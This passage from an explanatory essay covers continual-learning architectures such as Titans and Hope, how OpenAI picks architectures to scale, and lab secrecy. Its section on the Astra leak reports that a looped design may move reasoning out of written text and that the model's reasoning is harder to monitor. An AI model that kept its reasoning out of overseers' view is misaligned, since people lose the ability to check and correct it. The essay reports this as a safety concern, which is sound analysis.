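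The last experiment by Di Nepi and colleagues is the closest to continual learning. They froze everything except the memory, which they trained on new articles. After 50 passes through the data, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more training they slowly got worse. The researchers suspect that the frozen matrices kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their models were tiny, so this is weak evidence against Titans at scale, but it suggests that updating one component may not be enough.

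### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning*, a version of which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Pretraining is the slowest, and updating a recurrent state with every token is among the fastest. A transformer has only the two extremes, because its attention takes in each token immediately and its feed-forward layers never change after training.

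The Hope architecture replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of blocks that update on different schedules. Each block adds up the corrections from the tokens since its last update and applies them together. If one block updates every 512 tokens, another every 4,096 and a third every 32,768, they update about 195, 24 and 3 times over a text of 100,000 tokens. The fast block picks up new information quickly but also overwrites it quickly. The slow block may still hold what the fast one has lost, and because training links the blocks' starting weights, the fast block can recover some of the lost knowledge.

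Hope also extends the Titans memory. In Titans, the matrices that produce keys and values stay fixed after pretraining. Hope turns them and the gates into small memories that change as the model reads, so how it stores information also changes. A second version, Hope-Attention, keeps ordinary attention and adds only the multi-speed blocks.

The team tested forgetting by converting the feed-forward blocks of two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 3 billion weights, and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The main baseline was the same Llama with the same extra training but unchanged blocks. In one test, the models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the prompt. The baseline could learn each language separately, but when it learned them one after the other, its scores fell almost to the level it reached from pretraining alone. Hope did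 better with each added level of memory, and with three extra levels it almost matched the baseline's scores on the separate languages.

In another test, the models sorted customer queries and encyclopedia entries into categories that arrived in stages. Hope beat in-context learning, elastic weight consolidation (which penalizes changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on), and a method that uses a separate learner alongside the model. But Behrouz and colleagues left a strong competitor called Cartridges out of their document tests, because Hope uses more memory and the two methods need very different amounts of computation.

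They also trained models from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens:

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope | Hope-Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight benchmarks, 1.3 billion weights | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 | not listed |
| SWDE (extracting facts from web pages) | 71.4 | 60.8 | 65.9 | not listed |
| FDA (extracting facts from documents) | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 | not listed |
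| Finding one long identifier in 16,000 tokens | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| Finding one of many similar entries in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 60.8 |

Hope does well on general benchmarks but loses to the transformer at retrieval, much as Mamba-3 did. The paper describes Hope as closing the gap on fact extraction, but that overstates the result, since Hope scored 41.9 and the transformer 67.3. Hope-Attention, which can look up individual tokens, does about as well as the transformer on the retrieval tests. Removing the multi-speed blocks lowered Hope's average on the general benchmarks by only 0.8 points, so their value would have to come from reducing forgetting.

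The paper also states that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more. It classes test-time training as a form of in-context learning, since what the memory learns disappears with the context. *ATLAS* (2025), an earlier follow-up to Titans, uses the term "test time memorization" for the same reason. A model with a Titans memory may retain information from the start of a very long document, yet have none of it the next day unless someone saves the memory's weights.

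### Later work on learning at test time

Researchers have since tried these ideas in other settings. *VisionHOPE* (2026) reports that Hope's self-modifying update was unstable in image models until the team limited the size of each step. *Decision Titan* (2026) uses the Titans memory in reinforcement learning from recorded data.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) starts from existing language models instead of a new design. As the model reads a prompt, it compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one and uses the errors to update some of its weights. The paper's practical motivation is that models with long context windows still fail to use information inside the window. The method is more likely to become part of transformers than to replace them, since a lab could add it to a transformer it already has.

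Hope imitates only the stage of human memory formation that happens while a person is awake. Behrouz has moved on to memory consolidation during a kind of "sleep", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nested Learning*, an interview with him. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, praised Nested Learning as a possible paradigm shift, according to the same interview.

### The dispute over architecture

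Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, used to believe that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last thing needed for artificial general intelligence. He now thinks that models also need to learn after deployment, and he and Rohan Anil founded Core Automation to build an architecture that can. According to 机器之心, Tworek argues that the real learning still happens in the lab, where staff collect examples and retrain a model when it fails at something new.

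Tworek considers in-context learning flexible but too small and too short-lived. Coding tools, for example, have to compress their context after a while, and a model that remembers only its last few dozen minutes isn't learning in the long term. He considers fine-tuning too wasteful and too prone to forgetting. Reinforcement learning usually depends on many parallel attempts with a clear reward. This resembles practicing a football kick more than learning mathematics, where a person may connect ideas without any reward. He therefore wants to build learning into the architecture, so that the model itself can determine which experiences to keep and how to combine them with what it has already learned.

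In an earlier interview, summarized by Stellar Moments, he said that models become "hopeless pretty quickly" once their first approach fails, because they cannot update their knowledge from the failure. Anil adds that a design that runs badly on real hardware has no practical value. This is a minor problem for Titans, whose memory trains slightly more slowly than Mamba-2 and slows further as the memory network gets deeper. Neither founder insists on abandoning the transformer completely.

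Others who want lasting learning would change how models are trained. Rich Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and expects the cure to come from the ideas behind continual backprop, his group's training algorithm. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the startup Engram say they want to train each team's knowledge into a separate copy of a model.

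Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disputes that the field has neglected continual learning. In April 2026, an interviewer on the podcast Unsupervised Learning asked him about the new labs working on it, some of which had hired from OpenAI. Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning* reproduces his answer. Pachocki said he was "a little bit confused" by the movement. He agreed that "continual learning is really the thing", but said OpenAI was already working toward it. He pointed to the title of the GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", and said people were excited about GPT-3 because it could learn in context. He described reinforcement learning as a way to make models do that more efficiently.

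The interviewer then asked whether scaling up pretraining and reinforcement learning was the best path. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had made the most progress this way so far, and that he expected both new ideas and many gains from scale alone. He did not claim that the transformer needs no changes. Pachocki and Tworek disagree partly over the definition of continual learning, since only Pachocki counts learning within a context.

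The practical question is whether a model with fixed weights can get the same benefit from outside help. An agent can save notes to a file and load them in the next session, a search program can retrieve old documents, and the lab can retrain the model every few months. People can read, correct and delete notes, and adding one doesn't damage the model's other skills. At Kimi K3's price for cached input, 50,000 tokens of notes add only 1.5 cents to each request. A provider that changed a billion weights for each customer would have to store about 2 GB per customer, and nobody could easily check what those weights contained.

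A model that relies on notes has to find and use the right one at the right moment, and models often fail at this in long-context tests. Notes also suit facts better than skills. A note can easily record that a client moved to Lisbon, but an experienced engineer's sense of which test failures matter may be impossible to write down at any length. If most of what people learn at work is skills like this, Tworek has the stronger case.

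### A test that could settle it

Hope's language test covers two languages and uses models of at most 8 billion weights. In a more convincing test, a model as large as those leading labs deploy would learn perhaps 100 different tasks over several weeks, with its context cleared between sessions. Researchers would score it on each task right after it learned the task and again at the end, and would also measure its general abilities. Both scores are necessary because a model that reaches 85% on each new task but averages 50% on all of them at the end has forgotten far more than one that drops from 75% to 73%.

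The right comparison would be with an equally large transformer that uses saved notes, retrieval and periodic retraining, with the same total computation for both. If the new design did clearly better without losing its older skills, Tworek and Anil would have strong evidence that lasting learning belongs in the architecture. If the transformer did as well, Titans and Hope could still be useful for handling very long texts with less computation, which is what most of their published tests measure.

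## How OpenAI decides which new architectures to try

Google has tested Hope, its design for continual learning, only in models of up to 8 billion weights. Few companies have enough chips to test whether such a design still works at the size of the leading models, and those companies seldom explain how they choose what to try. The most detailed account from inside one of them comes from Jerry Tworek, who joined OpenAI in 2019, rose to vice president of research and left in January 2026. OpenAI's current research leaders have also described how they divide the company's computing power, and they confirm several points in his account.

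### From a small test to a large one

In August 2026 Tworek told the live show MTS that OpenAI had made three or four serious attempts at a new architecture during his seven years there. By his account, each began with a test in small models, which took at least three months. If the results were good, the researchers had to persuade about ten decision-makers to give them people and chips. Scaling the design up then took another three to six months. Most attempts failed because the ordinary transformer improved so much in the meantime that the new design lost its appeal, or because colleagues added the new design's useful parts to the transformer and dropped the rest.

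According to *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, 许's Chinese account of the interview, Tworek thinks nobody has replaced the transformer because trying takes too much work. Until recently, the code for a new design was very hard to write, and scaling one up could occupy dozens of people for months. Attempts were also rare. Four nine-month projects in a row would fill only three of his seven years at OpenAI.

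An unusual idea can easily fail at the approval stage. Tworek did not say that all ten people had to agree, but if they did, and each had an independent 80% chance of saying yes, the project would go ahead only 11% of the time. Real managers influence one another, so the true odds are probably better. Strict approval is also useful, because most ideas that look good in a small test turn out not to work, as Google's 2021 test of published improvements suggests.

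The project then has to keep up with improvements to the transformer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new design has a compute multiplier of 1.5 in its first test, meaning the transformer needs 1.5 times as much compute to match it. Over the next nine months, the many colleagues who work on the transformer halve the compute it needs. Some of their gains, such as cleaner training data, will probably help the new design just as much. Others, such as faster chip code for attention, may not help it at all. The last column below assumes that they also add a part of the new design to the transformer, which reduces the compute it needs by a further factor of 1.3.

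| Transformer gains that also help the new design | Multiplier after nine months | Multiplier if the transformer borrows that part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Half (a factor of 1.41) | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| All | 1.50 | 1.15 |

In three of the six cases the new design is now worse than the transformer, and a 6% lead would hardly justify rebuilding the company's software. Dropping the project would be reasonable in those cases even though the idea was good, and OpenAI could still keep part of the benefit by absorbing the idea into the transformer. OpenAI would lose far more by dropping a design with a steeper scaling curve. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with every increase in compute, and a nine-month project at modest scale might have shown only a small part of it.

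### How OpenAI divides up its compute

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, rank a spreadsheet of about 300 research projects every one to two months. OpenAI uses the ranking to set priorities and allocate compute. Chen described the process in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with the podcast Core Memory, when OpenAI had about 500 researchers. He said that people try to make "backroom deals" for GPUs, and that the hardest decisions are which projects not to fund.

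By June 2026 OpenAI was concentrating on fewer projects. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen listed three main research groups: pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training, which shape how a trained model behaves. The leaders pick perhaps three to five projects from each group and assign large blocks of compute to them. Managers also get compute to use on ideas they believe in.

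An unusual idea can get a small test without the approval of the ten decision-makers, because a single manager can fund it from a flexible pool. If each of ten managers independently had a 20% chance of funding an idea, the chance that at least one would fund it would be 89%. A pool is much less likely to cover a large run, which would normally need a place among the 9 to 15 bets.

In the interview where he said the new continual-learning labs confused him, Pachocki described how OpenAI sets research priorities. The Transcript Desk reproduces the passage in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. OpenAI sets aside a large share of its compute for the most scalable methods, those it considers most responsible for general gains in intelligence. He conceded that this isn't always the most efficient use of the chips, since they could slightly speed up many smaller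 projects instead, but he worries that OpenAI would spread itself too thin. To set priorities, the leaders ask whether they understand a method, whether it will scale, and whether they can build on it later.

A new architecture does badly on the first of these questions because it has only a few small runs, while the transformer has years of measurements at every size. It could do very well on the second, but only a large run would show that. So although Pachocki's rule is meant to find methods that will scale, it favors methods that have already been scaled.

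OpenAI has plenty of compute for experiments overall. Chen told Core Memory that more of it goes into exploration than into training the models OpenAI releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about $500 million of this, roughly 10%, paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI combined reports on OpenAI's total compute bill with its own estimates of the cost of each final run. It counted models released from April 2024 to March 2025, so the periods differ slightly, but this would hardly change the conclusion. Epoch AI has since found a similar pattern at other labs.

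The other 90% covers trial runs that prepare for a big training run, the production of artificial training data, and all kinds of basic research, including work on new architectures. OpenAI has not published how much goes to possible successors to the transformer. Even 1% of the 2024 total would have been $50 million. That would pay for 500 experiments the size of Allen-Zhu's largest architecture experiments, which cost roughly $100,000 each, or for a single run at a tenth of what OpenAI spent on all its final runs that year. OpenAI can easily pay for small tests, so the hard choice is which design to use for the one large run.

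### How o1 got its GPUs

Reserving compute for proven methods makes it hard to prove a new one, because some methods need a lot of compute before they show results. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers, for example, showed a clear benefit only in long training runs. A team with a similar idea would not have had the early results it needed to get that compute.

Tworek told MTS how his own project, which led to o1, got out of this trap. That model was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering. In early 2019, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already told a staff meeting that the company should train a huge generative model on all the data it could get and then apply reinforcement learning. When GPT-3 began training, Tworek's first thought was how to apply reinforcement learning to it, and the resulting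 experiments led to the first version of Codex, OpenAI's coding model. For a long time the gains were small, because the data, the algorithms and the experimental setup were not good enough to scale.

Then one experiment showed signs of working. According to 许, Pachocki told Tworek that GPUs were now available and asked him to test whether the result would hold at a larger scale. Tworek said the team then worked three times as hard on the datasets, systems and experiments it needed to show that the method would keep scaling. Good results made the team more enthusiastic, which led to more results. The team eventually scaled up reinforcement learning by several orders of magnitude, and o1 and its successor o3 followed.

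Pachocki ended the deadlock by granting the compute while there was still little evidence. Chen, who still runs research at OpenAI, gives much the same account. He told Core Memory that the bet on reasoning was very unpopular at first because pre-training and post-training were both going well. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* he recalled people asking, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credited Pachocki and Sutskever with the conviction to start, and said it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the project. Chen has an interest in making OpenAI look bold, but Tworek now runs a rival company and also describes the resistance and credits Pachocki with overcoming it, so the account is probably right.

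o1 is weaker evidence about architecture, because it did not need a new one. The team could apply reinforcement learning to transformers that OpenAI had already trained, using much of its existing software. If the method had failed, the company would have lost some GPU time and a few people's work. A new architecture needs a model trained from scratch and new code to run it, and every team that has tuned its methods to the transformer has to tune them again. Because o1 succeeded, any successor to the transformer now has to respond well to reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. MiniMax's linear-attention model M1 ran into trouble during reinforcement learning.

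### How much one insider can tell

The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports the reasons Tworek gave for leaving in a January 2026 interview, days after his departure. He said that competition forces companies to show constant strength in order to keep users and justify their spending on GPUs. Teams have fixed responsibilities, which makes it hard to organize research that cuts across them. Very high pay also makes researchers afraid to risk their jobs on research that is unlikely to succeed. OpenAI has reportedly dropped a rule that made new employees wait for their shares, and The Decoder notes that this could encourage risk-taking, since people would have less to lose.

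The complaint about fixed teams fits Chen's description of the organization. A model that keeps learning after release would be partly the pre-training team's work and partly the reinforcement learning team's, and the alignment team would have to check a system whose behavior keeps changing. None of the three could build it alone. OpenAI had about 30 people when Tworek joined, and Stellar Moments quotes him as saying that "you could just walk around and talk to everyone."

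Tworek is a good source on how a project moved through OpenAI, because he spent seven years there and took one unpopular idea to a product. His account is less useful for judging whether the abandoned architectures deserved to survive. Neither he nor OpenAI has published their designs, their sizes or their losses at the time of cancellation, so outsiders can't tell a good design that lost support from a bad one that managers were right to stop. The MTS host introduced him for work ranging from robotics to Codex and the reasoning models, but mentioned no architecture project, so he may not have been directly involved in some of the attempts. His count of three or four also depends on what he regards as serious, and it probably leaves out small-scale tests of new architectures among Chen's 300 projects.

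He also has a reason to describe large labs as bad at this kind of work. The Decoder reported that his new company, Core Automation, says it is developing architectures that scale better than transformers. Investors are more likely to back a small lab if they think OpenAI cannot do the same thing. His account could still be right, and he may have founded the company because he believes it.

Part of the account may already be out of date. Tworek says that AI coding agents have made it much easier to write the code for an experiment, and that cutting an experiment from a month to a day would make it 30 times faster. OpenAI has the same tools, and Pachocki said in spring 2026 that Codex did most of the company's coding. If agents sped up the three-month small test by a factor of 30, it would take three days. Scaling would still take three to six months, because much of that time is spent waiting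 for large training runs. The whole path would take about three to six months instead of six to nine, not counting the time it takes to persuade people. Many more designs would then pass a small test and compete for the same few large runs.

### Noam Shazeer's new job

OpenAI told its staff on June 17, 2026 that Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, was joining from Google. According to 凤凰网's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), Chen announced that Shazeer would lead architecture research, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had waited ten years to work with him. In a post translated in 虎嗅网's *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), Shazeer called leaving a hard decision and said he was proud of what he and his colleagues had built at Google.

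He had left Google before. In 2020 he helped build Meena, a chatbot that outperformed similar systems, but Google considered it too risky to release. He left in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2024 Google brought him back through a deal worth about $2.7 billion and made him a technical leader of Gemini, where he led the pre-training of new models.

龙 reports in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”* that Shazeer's job at OpenAI is to explore new architectures and to keep developing the existing transformer. Having both tasks could help a new idea, because he can compare it fairly with the transformer and will know which parts are worth moving from one to the other. It could also make it even more likely that the transformer absorbs the idea, since adding a part to the transformer brings a benefit sooner than replacing it.

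He helped design the transformer, which displaced recurrent networks, and most of his later contributions improved it. He worked on mixture of experts and on sharing keys and values between attention heads, and he helped develop most of the changes that did best in Google's 2021 test.

A head of architecture research with Shazeer's standing could back a new design before the evidence is complete, as Pachocki did with o1. Chen says that researchers at OpenAI take a respected manager's conviction seriously, so Shazeer might also need less time to persuade them. Tworek is skeptical of star hires in general. He said in a January interview that researchers who change companies rarely have the same impact again, because results depend more on a lab's culture and structure than on individuals. Shazeer's third period at Google, which began in 2024, is at least a partial counterexample, though he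 was returning to a company he already knew.

Shazeer's appointment is too recent to judge by results. If he started a project on his first day and it took as long as the ones Tworek describes, it would finish scaling between December 2026 and March 2027, and any full training run would come after that. OpenAI does not reveal which layers its leading models use, so it could release a successful new design without outsiders knowing.

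### The case for keeping the transformer

Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs no further breakthrough of this kind. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he says its three foundations, transformers, large-scale pre-training and reasoning, are all in place. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took a similar position in 2026, telling Big Technology in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models could go was over: "it is going to go to AGI."

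McGrew knew OpenAI's research from the inside as well as Tworek did, but reached the opposite conclusion. They disagree mainly about what is missing. Tworek believes a model has to retain what it learns from its own experience, which is hard to do with fixed weights. McGrew thinks the remaining work is to scale and refine what exists, and recent progress partly supports him. The step from GPT-4 to o1 was one of the largest gains of the past few years, and it came from a new training method, not a new architecture.

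But a transformer could be good enough to reach general intelligence and still be an expensive way to do it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A design that did all the same work with a multiplier of 1.5 would save about $17 billion of that. OpenAI can therefore bet its main models on the transformer, as Brockman says it does, and still have good reason to pay Shazeer to look for something better.

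Chen's view falls somewhere between Tworek's and McGrew's. Asked in June whether AI research still needed completely new bets, he said there were some, "but probably not that many". He expects models to take over more of the innovation, so he asks which big human ideas can still produce results before that happens. He called the window for such ideas small, though he said OpenAI was trying some fairly significant ones.

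OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, 21 months after Shazeer joined. That leaves time for only two nine-month architecture projects in a row, or more if OpenAI runs several at once. Automated researchers would suggest and code many more designs than people can, but each promising design would still need a large training run, and someone would have to decide which designs get the chips.

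## What Google and other large labs publish and what they keep secret

OpenAI stopped describing the architecture of its leading models in 2023, and Anthropic and Google now publish little more about theirs. Google's researchers still publish new designs, including Titans and Hope, but the company keeps most of the design of its main model, Gemini, secret.

### What the model reports leave out

Google published the transformer in 2017 in enough detail for anyone to build one. OpenAI was almost as open in 2020, when its paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights, the number of layers and the length of the vectors. In its March 2023 technical report, OpenAI described GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style model" but withheld its size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

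The GPT-4 report includes a chart showing that OpenAI had predicted the model's final loss from small test runs. The chart gives the compute of each run as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the prediction worked but not how much compute any run used.

The 2026 reports are much longer and mostly about safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and about one covers training. It describes training on "a proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data, then further training to shape the model's behavior. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning. Neither account gives the number of layers or the type of attention.

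Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as a transformer with a mixture of experts but leaves out its size. Google publishes more about its openly available models, since anyone who downloads the weights can see the design anyway. Its developer page *Gemma 4 31B* gives the number of total and active weights in the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Published design |
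|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 96 transformer layers |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Secret | Secret | "Transformer-style" |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Secret | Secret | Transformer with mixture of experts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | Secret | Secret | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Secret | Secret | None |
| Gemma 4, mixture-of-experts version (2026) | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | Complete |
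| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Complete |

The EU's AI Act has made labs publish more about their training data, in documents such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The summary's one clue about architecture is OpenAI's statement that Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". This is consistent with a new design, since a lab that wanted to change its architecture thoroughly would normally train a new model. But it is weak evidence, because labs also train ordinary transformers from scratch.

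### Why Google publishes designs and hides Gemini

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

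According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work that showed Google's own models performing less well or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If that is right, the published record probably makes the leading models look better than they are. Evidence that Gemini handles long texts poorly, for example, would help anyone designing an alternative.

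Google can publish Titans without revealing much about Gemini. The Titans paper tests its idea only in small models, so it doesn't show whether the idea works at Gemini's size or alongside Gemini's other components. Most such ideas fail. In the invented example from the section on Google's 2021 test, 114 ideas looked like successes but only 16 really worked. A rival could learn about all 114 by reading papers, but the list of the 16 is more valuable and costs millions of dollars to produce.

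For the same reason, the fact that Google published a design is weak evidence that Gemini uses it, and may even be evidence that it doesn't. If Google used 100 of its researchers' 1,000 ideas, and reviewers blocked 80% of those but only 10% of the rest, Google would publish 20 ideas that it uses and 810 that it doesn't. Only 2.4% of the published ideas would be in Gemini, compared with 10% without review. An embargo weakens this inference, because a paper published after a six-month delay could describe something Google has been using all along.

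Google publishes some research on the transformer's weaknesses. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, a DeepMind paper described by 虎嗅网, argues that transformers that only pass information forward are bad at keeping track of a changing situation. For instance, a model running a number-guessing game may give contradictory hints. The paper suggests that people at Google are looking for a better design, but it doesn't show that Gemini uses one.

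The Gemma models are a better guide to Gemini's design. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* reports that Gemma 4 comes from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3, so the two probably share many parts. But Google DeepMind's *Model cards* also lists DiffusionGemma and the recurrent hybrid RecurrentGemma in the Gemma family. Gemini can hardly use all these designs at once, and outsiders can't tell which of them, if any, Google has tried at full scale.

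### How labs protect a technique

Labs protect a model's weights much like any other valuable file. OpenAI, for example, encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and restricts access to them. Techniques are harder to protect because, according to the policy research organization RAND, they are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". A researcher can memorize a few lines of code, but would have to copy 2.8 terabytes to take the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3, at one byte per weight.

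A lab can protect its secrets by telling people only what they need for their own work. Suppose it has ten secret improvements, each with a compute multiplier of 1.2, for a combined multiplier of 6.2. Someone who knows two of them and joins a rival brings a multiplier of only 1.44. But any of the 45 pairs of improvements could clash in a large run, and somebody has to know both improvements in a pair to notice, so the lab can't divide its knowledge too finely. OpenAI seems to have restricted knowledge in this way on the project that became o1. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the project was codenamed Strawberry and that its workings were a closely kept secret even inside the company.

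Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes safeguards that limit the model's use in developing other leading language models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi interprets them as a way to keep rivals from using Claude for research relevant to training such models.

Contracts and courts give labs limited help in keeping research secret. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce non-compete agreements. Britain enforces them within limits, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was keeping some departing staff in London on paid leave for up to a year, twice as long as its embargo on papers.

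Trade-secret cases have mostly concerned copied files. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them. Elon Musk's company xAI has had less success suing OpenAI. It sued in September 2025, accusing OpenAI of hiring xAI's staff to get at its secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it did not point to misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version. A case over an architectural idea would be even harder to litigate, since a researcher who remembers a formula leaves no record of having copied it.

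### How ideas get out anyway

Unpublished findings probably spread between labs mainly through people who change jobs. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that 60% of the research and engineering staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined three direct rivals, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Even researchers who are careful not to share secrets know which approaches failed, and can steer a new employer away from them without describing the work.

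Developers reveal the most about an architecture when they publish a model's weights and the code to run it. Anyone can then see the number of layers, the type of attention and the size of the cache. Moonshot published Kimi Linear in October 2025, and by August 2026 Z.ai was using its recurrent layer in GLM-5.3-Flash.

Rivals have to study closed models through what they can measure, such as speed. Speed gives a rough limit on a model's size, because a chip has to read the weights it uses from memory for every token. A chip that reads 3 terabytes a second and writes 60 tokens a second can read at most 50 GB per token. If a service runs a model across eight such chips, the weights and cache read for each token can total at most about 400 GB. But outsiders don't know the number of chips, and a small drafting model that proposes several tokens at once can make a large model look smaller than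 it is by speeding up its output.

Price is worse evidence. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, so an estimate of the model's size based on its price would have fallen to a fifth, though nothing suggests that its architecture changed.

Outside guesses about a lab's model can be badly wrong. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* describes OpenMythos, an attempt to reconstruct Anthropic's model. Its designers proposed a looped model that reasons entirely in internal numbers, without generating intermediate tokens. That doesn't fit Claude Mythos 5.1, which writes out its thinking. Anthropic has tested how well the model can control what it writes there.

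### The leak about Astra

A few days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that part of it was a looped transformer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, because looping moves some reasoning out of the written text. Others were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

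Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. Raschka quotes his reply that the depth of computation in Astra "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so this comparison, like the chart from 2023, is relative to an unknown number. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could take a token through up to 200, for example by running 100 layers twice or 150 different layers once.

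Raschka considers it highly likely, but unconfirmed, that Astra uses looping. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming it. Raschka also doubts that looping explains much of Astra's performance. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper he cites, compared looped and ordinary transformers with about the same number of weights, cache size and compute per token. It estimated that looping cut training compute by 6.8% to 18%, a multiplier of roughly 1.07 to 1.22. This matched comparison is a better guide to what a large lab would gain than the studies Kahn mentions, which reported savings of 50% to 90%.

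The leak prompted Pachocki to disclose a limit on depth that was missing from the system card's account of training, and to promise more details of the architecture later. The system card reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki attributes the trend to causes other than architecture. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the design, which OpenAI keeps from safety researchers as well as from rivals.

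### How long a secret lasts

Nobody seems to have measured this well, but a few cases have dates:

| Technique | Model's release | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts in GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023, from a claim on a podcast that OpenAI never confirmed |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning in o1 | September 2024 | January 2025, when DeepSeek published a method with similar results |
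| Looping in Astra | September 2026 | Days before release, from a press report |

The gaps are four months or less, but they are counted from release, which understates how long the secrets lasted. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so OpenAI had the design to itself for about ten months. Rivals learned from the podcast claim that a mixture of experts could work at that scale, while they learned from DeepSeek's paper how to train a reasoning model. The list also leaves out secrets that never leaked, so it makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. DeepMind's six-month embargo may be the nearest thing to a lab's own estimate of how long a secret lasts.

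Rivals also need time to use a secret once they learn it. Z.ai took about ten months to adopt Moonshot's layer, even though Moonshot had published the design and code. A rival that hears only a rumor has to reinvent the details and then wait for its next large training run. A lab's lead therefore probably lasts most of a year, even when the secret gets out within a few months.

### What secrecy costs

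If a design with a multiplier of 1.5 would save OpenAI about $17 billion of its planned compute spending for 2026, six months of sole use would be worth more than $8 billion, far more than the reputation a lab gains from one good paper.

The clearest drawback of this secrecy is that labs may repeat each other's failures. Jerry Tworek described three or four architecture attempts at OpenAI, none of which led to a published account of what went wrong, so Google or Anthropic may have spent months on the same ideas. Some repetition is useful, though, because an idea can fail through poor tuning or unsuitable code. If a good design has a 50% chance of succeeding at any one lab, five labs that try it independently have a 97% chance that at least one will succeed. If the first lab published a failure, the other four might not try. Detailed accounts of failed attempts would help more than silence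 or a bare verdict, because other labs could see whether the idea or the execution was at fault.

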